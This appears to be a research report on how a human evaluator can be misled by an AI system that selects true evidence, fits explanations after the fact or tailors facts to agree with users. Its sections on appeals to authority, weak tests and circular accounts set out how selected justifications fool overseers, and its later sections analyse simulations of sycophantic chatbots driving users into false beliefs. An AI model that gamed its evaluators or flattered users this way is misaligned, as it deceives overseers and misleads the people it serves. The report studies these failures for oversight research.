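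Taken at face value, the weak argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But the evaluator sees it only when the strong one is missing, which happens for 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of right answers and 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of wrong ones. The true ratio is therefore 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. If her prior that the answer is right is 0.6, she should lower it to 0.36. If she took the argument at face value, she would raise it to 0.69.

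Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether people reason this way only when they expect a speaker to lead with his best evidence. Their game, the Stick Contest, has five hidden sticks between one and nine inches long. One contestant wins if a judge decides the average length is above five inches, and the other wins if she decides it is below. Both contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows her one. If the first contestant shows a six-inch stick, it supports his case because it is longer than five inches. But if it is the longest of them all, the average is probably below five.

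The 723 participants first looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. They then acted as judges. Two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in his claim was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the evidence backfired. The other third expected a weaker stick, and their average was 50.1.

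This supports the idea that the effect comes from reasoning about the speaker. Barnett and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the judgements, and the best-fitting model linked each judge's reaction to what she expected of contestants. It did far better than the simplest alternative, in which judges move their belief up or down from a neutral starting point, but its lead over the other models was smaller than the standard errors of the scores. The researchers didn't manipulate what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were.

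Two thirds is more encouraging than Enke's results would suggest, perhaps partly because participants had just been thinking about what a contestant would show, which could have worked like Enke's hint. They also knew that nine inches was the maximum, so they could recognise weak evidence. The evaluator of the caching answer has no such scale. A coincidence of dates is weak evidence if the system could easily have reproduced the crash, but fairly strong if the dates were all anyone could have found.

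Reasoning perfectly about weak evidence gives a judge little protection against a persistent sender. In the ten-try example, 89% of wrong answers come with an argument as good as those for the right ones. By being suspicious of weak arguments, the judge catches the sender only when his search has failed. She may also penalise an honest system that reports the first relevant fact it finds, if she assumes that fact is the best it could find.

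### When selection helps an evaluator who understands it

More searching always lowers the likelihood ratio of a favourable argument, but it doesn't always make an informed evaluator's verdicts worse. It does with the original numbers, where the evaluator with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 reaches about 80 correct verdicts in 100 if the sender tries once, but 70 if the sender tries ten times, because she then has to ignore the argument and reject everything.

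Now suppose favourable arguments are rare, and each try finds one for 20% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. With one try, the likelihood ratio is 20, but the sender finds no argument for 24 of the 30 right answers, and about 75 of the evaluator's 100 verdicts are correct. With ten tries, the ratio drops to about 9, which is still enough for approval. The sender now finds an argument for 27 of the 30 right answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, and about 90 of her verdicts are correct. The evaluator gains because the longer search finds evidence for right answers that a single try would usually miss.

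Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, work out when selection helps if evidence comes in degrees, like a test score. For example, an examiner might let a candidate choose which questions to answer from a longer list. In the simplest version of their model, each score is the true quality plus random noise, and the evaluator sees the highest of $k$ scores. She knows $k$, so she can demand a higher score than she would from a single random test.

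Whether that is enough depends on the shape of the noise. In the following example, right answers score one unit higher than wrong ones on average, and the noise has a scale of one unit. In every case, the evaluator sets her cutoff so that 30% of wrong answers pass.

| Type of noise | Right answers rejected, one random score | Right answers rejected, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32% | 10% |
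| Gumbel | 38% | 38% |
| Exponential | 18% | 37% |

With normal noise (the bell curve), very high scores are so rare that the best of ten varies much less than a single score, so it gives the evaluator a more precise measurement once she corrects for the upward shift. But lucky high scores are more common with exponential noise, and the best of ten then varies more than a single score.

The exponential case has another disadvantage. The noise is never negative, so a low enough score proves that an answer is wrong. She can detect 63% of wrong answers this way from a single random score, but only 1% from the best of ten. The Gumbel distribution lies exactly between the two. Taking the best of $k$ scores shifts the distribution up by $\log k$ without changing its shape, so she can subtract $\log k$ and judge the answer as well as she could from a single random score.

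In general, whether more selection helps depends on $F(x)$, the probability that the noise is below $x$. For a single reported score, more selection always helps if $\log(-\log F)$ is concave and always hurts if it is convex. As $k$ grows without limit, the best score reveals the truth exactly under normal noise but not under exponential noise.

All this assumes that she knows $k$. If she applies the cutoff for a single random score to the best of ten, the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 30% to $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%, whatever the shape of the noise. She then approves nearly everything, although the same selection would have made her more accurate if she had known $k$. Knowing only that the sender is biased doesn't help her much, because she can't tell a good answer from a mediocre one selected from more attempts.

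How the sender decides when to stop searching also matters. If he keeps trying until a result looks good enough, the evaluator sees only results above a cutoff, which is called truncation. Di Tillio and colleagues compare this with showing the best of a fixed number of results. With normal noise, truncation hurts the evaluator, while seeing the best of a fixed number helps her. When each result is simply a success or a failure, a sender who keeps trying always ends up with a success, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing the success doesn't change the evaluator's beliefs.

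They also show that selecting the highest score and selecting the lowest can't both be worse for the evaluator than picking one at random. Picking one at random amounts to drawing two scores and tossing a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower, without saying which. Telling the evaluator which one she has can't hurt her, so the two kinds of selection must, on average, be at least as good as a random score. A critic's worst evidence should therefore be informative when an advocate's best evidence misleads, again provided that the evaluator knows how hard the critic looked.

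An informed evaluator may even prefer selected evidence because it saves time. Reading one score is quicker than reading ten, and if searching takes the sender little effort and the noise has a thin enough tail, the best design for the evaluator leaves some of the selection to the sender. This matters to someone with forty more answers to review. But the evaluator must know the scale of the evidence and the number of attempts, and a written justification usually doesn't provide either.

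### Explanations fitted to facts she already has

A sender may also leave the evidence unchanged and tell the evaluator what it means, which adds no facts for her to check. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) analyse this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. A "model" is an explanation that assigns a probability to the known facts in each state of the world, so the sender supplies the likelihoods that the evaluator needs for Bayes' rule. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that she adopts his explanation if it makes the facts at least as probable as her own does, and then updates correctly.

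In their opening example, an investor has to judge an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Her own view is that the entrepreneur has some fixed chance of success, $\theta$, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose this view is correct. It gives the record a probability of

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,\theta^3\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{1}{60},$$

or about 1.7%, and it implies a 57% chance that the next company will succeed.

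The persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. On this account, the entrepreneur had one chance of success during the failures and a new one, drawn afresh, during the successes. The record's probability becomes

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta \;=\; \frac13\times\frac14 \;=\; \frac{1}{12},$$

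or 8.3%. This is five times as high as under the truth, so the investor adopts the story and raises her forecast to 80%.

The persuader wins because he saw the record before he chose where to put the break. Suppose the chance of success never changes, and he may claim one break anywhere in a record of five companies. In 30% of records, at least one such claim fits strictly better than the truth and makes the next success look more likely. A longer record gives him more places to put the break.

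An investor who had considered such changes in advance would be much harder to persuade. Suppose that before seeing the record, she gave a 10% probability to one change, equally likely at each of the four possible points. The persuader's story would then have a probability of 2.5% before she saw the record and about 11% after, and her forecast, averaged over all the possibilities, would be 61%. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, the investor has no such prior over explanations and can't come up with new ones. She also ignores the persuader's bias and his freedom to choose an explanation after seeing the facts. They say that their main results still hold when receivers demand a better fit from biased persuaders, or average over the explanations they have heard.

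The requirement that an explanation should fit does limit how far it can move her. Let $p$ be her prior that an answer is right, $h$ the known facts, $m$ the sender's explanation and $d$ her own. If she adopts $m$, her posterior is

$$\frac{p\,P_m(h\mid\text{right})}{P_m(h)} \;\le\; \frac{p}{P_m(h)} \;\le\; \frac{p}{P_d(h)}.$$

The first step holds because no probability exceeds 1, and the second holds because she adopts $m$ only if it fits at least as well as $d$. An explanation that makes the facts likely can't also make them very informative.

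Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate the limit with a broker who wants a client to buy a fund that had high returns last year. The client thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that high returns occur in 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones. The overall probability of high returns is therefore 35%, and the client's posterior that the fund is good is 43%, below the 50% at which he will buy.

The broker can't claim that only good funds have high returns, because high returns would then be as rare as good funds, at 20%, and the client's own view fits better. But he can say that all good funds and just under 19% of bad ones have high returns. This explanation fits exactly as well as the client's view and gives a posterior probability of 0.2/0.35, or 57%, that the fund is good, so the client buys. If the client had thought that only 10% of funds were good, no acceptable explanation could have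 raised his posterior above 33%.

For an evaluator with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula means that an explanation can win approval only if the facts have a probability of 60% or less under her own view. This protects her little, because almost any detailed record is less probable than that. The entrepreneur's record had a probability of 1.7% under the true explanation. An investor willing to accept any explanation could have ended up with a forecast of 99%.

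How easily the sender can mislead her depends largely on which explanations she will consider. Facts that allow only one interpretation constrain the sender, and with enough of them he can't move her far from the truth. But a longer crash log may make her easier to mislead if its facts are open to many interpretations. Suppose the crashes happen mostly at night, mostly on older phones, and stopped for three days in March. If someone honestly says the cause is unclear, these details look like coincidence. An explanation based on the caching code can account for each of them, because its author knew them when he wrote it.

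The evaluator may still be misled if somebody else tells her the truth. In the entrepreneur example, she already holds the true explanation and gives it up because the persuader's fits the facts better. Competition between persuaders creates a different problem because it favours explanations that make the past look inevitable, and facts that were bound to happen carry no information. If she is open to any explanation and two or more persuaders compete, she may end up back at her prior, even if the facts were good evidence. A rival can therefore cancel the effect of a misleading story without bringing her any closer to the truth.

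Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader with several listeners does better when he can give each of them a different explanation in private, because the explanation that works best depends on what the listener already believes. A chatbot normally writes to one person at a time, so it could tailor its explanations in this way.

The evaluator could test the persuader's explanation on later companies, since he can't fit his story to results that don't exist yet. If the entrepreneur really did change, about 80% of those companies should succeed instead of 57%. One more company would give her little evidence, because it would probably succeed under either account. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader who can revise his story after each new result still benefits in the cases they examine, and sometimes does better than if no new results had arrived.

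## Informal fallacies when the arguer selects them strategically

People who rely on an expert's word, or on a failure to find counter-evidence, often turn out to be reasoning well. This seems reassuring for someone who has to judge an AI system's justifications. The reassuring argument has four steps:

1. An argument is as strong as its likelihood ratio.
2. Many arguments that textbooks list as fallacies have likelihood ratios above one.
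3. People's judgements of arguments roughly follow these ratios.
4. So an evaluator who changes her mind because of such an argument is responding to evidence.

The first three steps have fairly good support. The second step covers much more than appeals to authority and arguments from ignorance. *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency* (Godden and Zenker, 2016) lists probabilistic analyses of appeals to popularity, personal attacks, slippery slopes, circular arguments and several other fallacies. The third step has weaker support, because the experiments mostly tested the direction of people's ratings or predicted group averages.

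But the fourth step follows from these three only with the added premise that the ratios the evaluator learned from ordinary arguers also hold for this one. Step 3 describes ratios across ordinary conversation, whereas the ratio for the argument in step 4 depends on how this arguer chose it. Among colleagues and friends, the two ratios are usually close enough that nobody needs to state the premise.

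An optimising sender only has to make this premise false. Bayes' rule holds whatever he does, and an expert's word remains good evidence in most conversations. He benefits if the evaluator responds to arguments consistently, because he can then predict which ones will win her approval. He could also try to disrupt her judgement, since, as Hahn and colleagues note, mood and distraction affect how persuasive people find a message. But he can succeed even if she is calm, attentive and good at judging ordinary arguments.

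### Three familiar arguments from a system that selects

The table shows what happens to three kinds of argument. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual AI system. In each case, the evaluator starts with a prior of 0.5 and uses the ratio she learned from ordinary arguers.

| Argument | Ratio from an ordinary arguer | Her posterior | Ratio from a selecting system | Correct posterior |
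|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An expert agrees with me" | 9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "My tests found no error" | 5 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| "It all fits together" | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |

For the appeal to authority, suppose that ten experts have published opinions on the question. Nine of them agree with the answer if it is right, and one agrees with it if it is wrong. An ordinary arguer reports the opinion of whichever expert he happens to know. That expert agrees with 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the ratio is 9. The AI system has read all ten and cites one who agrees. It can find one whether the answer is right or wrong, so the citation has a ratio of 1.

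The evaluator can confirm that the expert exists, works in the right field and said what the system quotes. These checks don't help her, because all three claims are true. She needs to know what the other nine experts said, which would settle the question.

In this example, she could expose the system by asking for a second expert, since a wrong answer has only one supporter. But if ten of a hundred experts in the field supported the wrong answer, the system could name up to ten. A list of supporters therefore means little unless she knows how many experts the system had to choose from.

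The argument from missing evidence depends on how good the tests are at finding errors. Suppose they never report an error in a right answer. If they catch 80% of wrong answers, they miss 20%, so "my tests found no error" has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. If the system picked tests that catch only 10%, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The statement is true in both cases, but it should raise the evaluator's probability that the answer is right from 0.5 to 0.83 with the stronger tests and only to 0.53 with the weaker ones.

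A large number of tests may not mean much either. Students in Hahn and colleagues' experiment were more convinced that a drug was safe after fifty studies than after one, which makes sense if each study could catch something the others missed. Sixteen independent tests that each catch 10% of errors would together catch about 81%, but two hundred tests that all look for the same 10% would catch only that 10%.

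This is probably the easiest of the three arguments to check. The evaluator could put twenty known errors into working programs and run the system's tests on them. Good tests would catch about 16 and poor ones about 2. But her check would mislead her if the system had run many sets of tests on its answer and reported one that happened to pass. That set might catch 80% of errors and still miss the one in the system's answer.

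Circular arguments are harder to assess. "God exists, because God exists" changes nobody's belief, but a longer circular argument can provide evidence. Hahn and Oaksford point out that justifications which depend partly on themselves are common in science, and that any theory in which statements are simply true or false would require rejecting them all.

Suppose the AI system says that the caching code serves outdated data, and that this explains why some entries in the crash log are out of order. It then offers the disordered entries as evidence for this diagnosis. The argument is circular, because the entries point to the caching code only if the system's explanation of them is correct. The account as a whole may still be some evidence for the diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis often leaves details that don't fit. If an engineer can give a coherent account of 90% of right diagnoses and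 30% of wrong ones, a coherent account has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the diagnosis.

An AI system can redraft its account until every detail fits. If it succeeds for 60% of wrong answers, compared with 90% of right ones, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5. If it succeeds for 90% of wrong answers too, coherence no longer helps the evaluator tell right answers from wrong ones. The account may be as well written as the engineer's, and the evaluator may find no mistake in it.

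Coherence can also make the source seem more reliable. Hahn and colleagues suggest that people think a new acquaintance is more expert if her argument is thorough and well structured. They also describe Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's formal models of how agreement between several reports should affect trust in their sources, and experiments in which people's judgements closely matched some of the models' predictions.

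Agreement is good evidence when the sources are independent. If three engineers each blamed one of ten components at random, all three would name the same one only 1% of the time. Three paragraphs from one AI system may agree just because the system wrote them to support the same answer.

### Whether one reliability score is enough

Supporters of the Bayesian account can reply that a Bayesian evaluator can model the source. Hahn and colleagues show that source and message together give "just another likelihood ratio", and that ratio can account for selection. The correct posteriors in the table come from this kind of calculation. An evaluator who models the sender correctly also can't expect to do worse than she would with no evidence. The reply is right, but it leaves open what the model has to include and how she would learn it.

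The simplest model gives each source one score for reliability. In Hahn and colleagues' example, an unreliable source sometimes misreports what it found because of random noise. But a system that selects true facts never misreports anything. If the evaluator checks fifty of its facts and all are true, she will give it a nearly perfect score, although it may have chosen every one to support a wrong answer.

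*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) distinguishes between a source that states a conclusion and one that reports evidence. A doctor may tell a patient that he has a disease, or that his blood test shows a raised level of some marker for it. In the second case, the patient may wonder whether she has reported the evidence accurately. An AI system can report every result accurately and still choose which results to report, so an evaluator who checks its facts measures only its accuracy.

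She might instead score the system by how often its answers turn out right. Suppose it endorses every answer it gives, and 80% of them are right. If she assumes that its endorsements are 80% accurate for both right and wrong answers, she will give each one a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With her prior of 0.8, this gives a posterior of 0.94. But the system endorses every answer whether it is right or wrong, so the ratio is actually 1 and she should stay at 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, she would approve everything when she should approve nothing.

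To avoid this mistake, she needs to know how often the system endorses right answers and how often it endorses wrong ones. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn two such rates from experience. Participants judged which of two imaginary policies, blue or green, was better. In each round they saw how five experts from a "news station" had voted.

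Participants spent 28 rounds with each of four stations. One station's experts backed the better policy 75% of the time, another's backed it 25% of the time, and a third's voted at random. The fourth station's experts favoured blue, backing it 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better.

A three-to-two vote for blue therefore makes blue 75% likely to be the better policy if it comes from the helpful station, but only 19% likely if it comes from the slanted one. The second figure is lower because the slanted station's experts would normally support a good blue policy by a larger margin.

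In the first experiment, 123 people found out the right answer after every round. On average, they learned to give little weight to the random station and to believe the opposite of what the misleading one reported. But when the slanted station voted three to two for blue, they were close to undecided, even though green was much more likely to be better. On average they corrected somewhat for the slant, but most individuals showed little sign of doing so.

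In the second experiment, 111 people saw only the votes of another panel, which was sometimes wrong. They showed no significant correction for the slant. Across the two experiments, participants rated the slanted station as fairly trustworthy, second only to the helpful one.

These stations were simpler than an AI system that selects its evidence, because each had a fixed slant and none adapted to the participants. An evaluator may also get worse feedback than the people in the second experiment did if nobody investigates the answers she approves.

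### Modelling the search and the goal

Even the two correct numbers only summarise the system's past behaviour. They can change if the system searches harder or pursues a different goal, so the evaluator has to model both its search and its goal to predict them.

Suppose two systems each follow ten separate lines of inquiry. As in the earlier search example, each line finds a favourable fact 80% of the time when the answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The first system presents a favourable fact only if most of the ten lines favoured the answer. This happens for about 97% of right answers and 0.6% of wrong ones, so the fact has a likelihood ratio of about 150. The second system, like the sender in that example, presents a favourable fact whenever it finds one, so the fact has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

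Both systems searched equally hard, and both may have shown her the same true sentence. A longer search makes that sentence stronger evidence from the first system but weaker evidence from the second. So she needs to know not only how much a system searched, but also what it does with unfavourable results and whether its lines of inquiry could have failed independently.

Her starting assumptions about unreliable sources matter too. The earlier example of a source that either reports the truth or tosses a coin is a case of a model by Bovens and Hartmann, which Merdes and colleagues examine. In the general version, an unreliable source gives a favourable report with some fixed probability $a$, whatever the truth is. If $r$ is the probability that the source is reliable, then $n$ favourable reports about the same answer have a likelihood ratio of

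$$\frac{r+(1-r)\,a^n}{(1-r)\,a^n},$$

assuming that an unreliable source draws each report separately.

Merdes and colleagues follow Bovens and Hartmann in setting $a$ to 0.5, so an unreliable source is as likely to report favourably as not. With $r = 0.6$, three favourable reports have a likelihood ratio of 13 and raise a prior of 0.6 to 0.95. But if the unreliable source is an advocate that always finds something favourable, $a$ is 1. The ratio then stays at 2.5, and the posterior at 0.79, however many reports arrive. An evaluator who assumes that unreliable sources report at random can therefore become almost certain just because an advocate keeps supplying arguments.

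The assumption also affects how much she trusts the source afterwards. With the same starting values, one favourable report raises the probability that the source is reliable from 0.6 to 0.64 if she assumes an unreliable source is a coin-tosser, but lowers it to 0.47 if she assumes an unreliable source is an advocate, because an advocate would have reported favourably anyway.

This model can therefore represent a simple advocate, which supports the claim that Bayesians can deal with strategic sources. But the evaluator has to suspect that the source is an advocate. Real systems also often fall between the two extremes, with an $a$ that depends on how easy it is to find favourable evidence for the question.

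### Learning about a source without knowing the answers

With enough known outcomes, the evaluator could estimate how often the system endorses wrong answers, but a precise estimate requires hundreds of known outcomes. She would have to start again if the developer gave the system more time to search, and she might not know about the change.

Without known outcomes, the evaluator can still revise her trust in a source according to whether it tells her things she finds plausible. Merdes and colleagues cite work including *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that people do something like this. But this method lets a source gain her trust by telling her what she already believes.

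Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated otherwise optimal reasoners who misjudge the quality of their evidence. Merdes and colleagues extended this work by comparing the Bovens and Hartmann model with one by Erik Olsson, in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. Each simulated reasoner received ten reports from one source and revised both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source.

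The reasoners that kept revising their trust in the source were about as accurate as one that never did, when they began with some trust and no knowledge about the claim. None of them learned to recognise a consistently wrong source, because they had started out trusting it and could not tell ten consistent false reports from ten consistent true ones. Olsson's model did better when the reasoner also knew how often claims of that kind were true, but it still failed in many cases. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem when there is no record of past successes.

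The sources in these simulations were often wrong, whereas a system that selects its evidence may report only true things. Such a system is probably harder to detect, because checking its reports would reveal no errors.

General caution might seem like a substitute for a good model of the sender. In older experiments, people saw coloured chips drawn from a bag and had to work out what it contained. They typically changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest this may have been reasonable if participants didn't fully trust the experimenter, who had usually fixed the "random" draws in advance.

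Suppose the evaluator is cautious in this way and treats every likelihood ratio of 4 as 2. One justification raises her credence from 0.6 to 0.75, which is below her threshold of 0.8. A second justification, which an AI system can easily write, raises it to 0.86. She also rejects honest answers that come with only one good justification. A uniform discount therefore makes her harder to persuade but no better at telling honest sources from strategic ones.

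Some Bayesian work deals with sources that have their own aims. Barnett and colleagues' Stick Contest is one example, although its judges knew how much evidence each contestant had to choose from. Schulz and colleagues mention models in which a sender tries to exploit the way a receiver draws conclusions, and the receiver tries to work out what the sender is doing. They didn't test this, but they say it would be interesting to study in their task. Economists also model similar kinds of persuasion, although they often assume that the receiver knows the sender's options and preferences.

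### A norm is not a protection

One can also reply that Hahn and Oaksford proposed the Bayesian account as a norm for judging the content of arguments, not as a defence against manipulative arguers. They explicitly don't claim that it is a complete theory of argument strength. They also say that people would still need rules for conducting a discussion, even if they had a perfect standard for judging content. If someone silences an opponent by force, for example, the strongest argument may never be heard. Godden and Zenker make the same point in a note.

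The norm specifies how far the evaluator should change her mind given a likelihood ratio. How well it protects her depends on how often her verdicts are right, which also depends on the arguer. Suppose half of 100 answers are right, and she judges each by a single expert's opinion, as in the first example. If ordinary arguers report whichever expert they happen to know, she gets 90 verdicts right. If the system always cites an expert who agrees with the answer, she approves all 100 and gets 50 right. She applies Bayes' rule equally well in both cases, using the same ratio of 9.

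The experiments on everyday argument are therefore good evidence that people aren't simply being irrational when they accept a so-called fallacy, but much weaker evidence that the arguments people accept lead them to the truth when somebody has optimised those arguments for approval.

The rules of discussion that Hahn and Oaksford mention wouldn't close this gap. One requires people to put forward only claims they believe, and another requires them to justify a claim when challenged. The colleague who searched two years of records for something to blame on the caching code could have followed both. He may sincerely have believed that the code was at fault, and he had a true fact ready when the evaluator asked for a reason. Neither rule required him to tell her about the evidence he had found against his claim.

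## Chatbots that select evidence to agree with the user

A chatbot can select evidence without favoring a conclusion of its own. People often rate answers more highly when the answers agree with them, so RLHF can make a model sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot may then select the evidence that supports the opinion the user has just expressed.

Two models of this process appeared in February 2026. One is by Chandra and colleagues, whose simulated users illustrated the ceiling on deception earlier in this report. The other is in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). Both show what happens to someone who correctly applies Bayes' rule to what such a chatbot tells her.

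### One round of conversation

In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user is unsure whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulations the claim is true, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion for or against the claim, with probabilities that match her beliefs. If she thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true, she speaks in favour of it 70% of the time.
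2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each one supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false.
3. The chatbot reports one of the two facts to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The two facts might be the day's headlines, one about a study of vaccines and autism and the other about a child's reaction to a flu shot. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever report, true or false, most strengthens the user's belief in the opinion she just expressed. If she said that vaccines worry her and the child had a severe allergic reaction, it might mention the reaction. If the child only had a sore arm, it might falsely claim that the study found a link between vaccines and autism.

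The chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction $\pi$ of the rounds and impartial in the rest. Its inputs don't include whether the claim is true, and its objective covers only the current round.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of $\pi$, from 0 to 1. They counted how many users fell into what they call a "catastrophic delusional spiral", meaning that at some point the user became at least 99% confident that the true claim was false.

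They also varied the user and the chatbot. A naive user takes the chatbot to be impartial. An informed user knows that it may be sycophantic, starts by treating every value of $\pi$ as equally likely, and revises her estimate during the conversation. A strictly factual chatbot can choose between the two true facts but can't invent anything.

| User | Chatbot | Top of the scale on the graph of results | Levels of $\pi$ with significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot |
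|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | May invent facts | 60% | 0.1 and above |
| Naive | Strictly factual | 60% | 0.1 and above |
| Informed | May invent facts | 1.5% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Informed | Strictly factual | 1.5% | 0.2 and above |

The vertical axis on the graphs for informed users goes only a fortieth as high as on the others, so a curve that looks equally steep represents a much smaller risk.

### How a naive user goes wrong

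The worst case is a naive user with a chatbot that may invent facts and always supports the user's opinion. Half of these users end up 99% confident that the claim is false, because the truth has no influence on their conversations. A user's first opinion is as likely to be wrong as right, the chatbot confirms it, and the confirmation makes her more likely to express it again.

A strictly factual chatbot can't always find a fact that agrees with the user. At least one of the two facts supports her 84% of the time when she speaks for the true claim, but only 64% of the time when she speaks against it. This difference favors the truth, but a few misleading facts early on can outweigh it. Once she thinks the true claim is more than about 71% likely to be false, most of the facts that a fully sycophantic chatbot shows her will be against it. If she starts at even odds, she passes that point once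 she has seen three more facts against the claim than for it.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of systems like this, where a user's opinion can settle into either of two interpretations, one of them delusional. It criticizes Chandra and colleagues for using only heuristic arguments to explain how the opinion moves from one to the other.

As in the earlier example with an impartial source, a naive user needs a lead of 12 facts against the claim to reach 99%. The model's probabilities therefore determine how many naive users would ever get there if the conversation had no limit:

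| Share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic | May invent facts | Strictly factual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The rates within 100 rounds can't be higher than these. Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helps a great deal, but a naive user is still much more likely to reach a false conclusion than she would be with an impartial chatbot. A factual sender who wanted her to reject the claim would be worse still, because he could show her a fact against it in 64% of rounds. Within 100 rounds, nearly every naive user would reach 99% confidence that the claim is false.

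Chandra and colleagues put $\pi$ at 50% to 70% for leading models, and if that is right, the middle row is the most relevant to real systems. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate and base it on measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025). The range may be too high for the harmful kind of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths give the overall rate of sycophancy in those measurements as 58.2%, but models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed in only 14.7% of cases.

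Chandra and colleagues also checked that the damage comes from agreement and not just from false reports. They simulated a chatbot that makes up reports at random, regardless of what the user says. If it does this in every round, a naive user's calculated chance of reaching 99% confidence in the wrong answer within 100 rounds is about 23%, compared with 50% if the made-up reports are chosen to agree with her. At every level of $\pi$ above zero, the random chatbot caused significantly fewer spirals than the sycophantic one.

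### Whether the users are ideal Bayesians

The title of Chandra and colleagues' paper says that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". The naive user is a doubtful example of an ideal Bayesian. She applies Bayes' rule correctly but assigns zero probability to sycophancy, so a hundred rounds of agreement can't make her suspicious. One could still call her ideal, since Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to assume at the start. But then her starting assumption is what misleads her, as it was for the evaluator who took hand-picked facts for random ones.

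The informed user is a fairer test, and the ceiling on deception applies to her. Here the ceiling is 1 in 99, but it limits the average over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, so the rate at a particular level may be higher. The published rates are consistent with this ceiling, since they all fit on a scale that ends at 1.5%. With 10,000 conversations at each level, a rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

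Even an impartial chatbot that the user fully trusted would mislead her in up to 0.8% of conversations. Averaged over her prior, a possibly sycophantic chatbot can therefore mislead her at most a few tenths of a percentage point more often. Chandra and colleagues answer this sort of point by citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is a fair point about large numbers of users, but it doesn't show that a well-informed individual runs a serious risk.

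The ceiling is this low partly because harm here means reaching 99% confidence in a false belief. For a user who would act on a false belief at 90% confidence, the ceiling would be 11%.

The result comes from a simulation with one set of probabilities, although Chandra and colleagues report that the pattern doesn't depend strongly on the values chosen. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* presents this simulation result as a proof.

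### Why moderate sycophancy is harder to discount

When the chatbot may invent facts, the informed user's risk declines once $\pi$ reaches 0.6. To mislead her, the chatbot has to please her often enough to reinforce a false belief and be honest often enough that she keeps believing what it says. At even odds, an impartial chatbot agrees with her about half the time, so it would agree twenty times in a row in fewer than one conversation in a million. An informed user who sees twenty agreements in a row concludes that the chatbot agrees with everything. She then assigns its reports a likelihood ratio close to 1, and her belief stays near 50%.

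A factual sycophant is harder to recognise than one that invents evidence. Even if it always tries to please, it finds a suitable fact only 74% of the time at even odds, which is about how often an inventing chatbot agrees when it is sycophantic in half of the rounds. In about 2% of conversations, an impartial chatbot would agree with the user at least 15 times in 20, so the user needs much longer to be sure that the chatbot is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is why the factual chatbot causes more spirals than the inventing one among informed users.

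There may be a second reason, judging by their numbers. Suppose an informed user knows that the factual chatbot always picks a pleasing fact when it has one. She says the claim is false, and the chatbot gives her a fact that agrees. Such a fact is available 84% of the time if the claim is false and 64% of the time if it is true, so it favours her view with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If no such fact is available, the chatbot gives her a fact that supports the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in the claim's favour. Both reports are real evidence, so her belief keeps moving, and an unlucky run of reports occasionally makes her 99% sure of the wrong answer. She would correctly ignore a chatbot that invents everything, so it couldn't mislead her in this way, but she would also learn nothing from it.

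Counting spirals therefore makes the factual chatbot look worse for informed users than it is, because the chatbot brings them closer to the truth on average.

### How far the prosecutor is a fair comparison

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user with Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who convicts too many defendants even though she knows the prosecutor's strategy. But the prosecutor always wants a conviction, whereas the chatbot will support either position. The prosecutor also designs his investigation for a judge who understands it, while the chatbot picks whatever would please a naive user, even when its actual user is informed. Finally, the judge knows the signal exactly, but the informed user has to estimate how sycophantic the chatbot is.

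The sycophantic chatbot resembles the prosecutor in that a receiver who understands the sender's method still makes some mistakes, though an impartial source also leads to some mistakes by chance. Unlike the prosecutor, the chatbot is not an optimal persuader, and nothing in its design makes it leave the user's belief just past the threshold for acting. The prosecutor can do far more damage because the judge acts at 50%, while a user who waits for 99% is much better protected.

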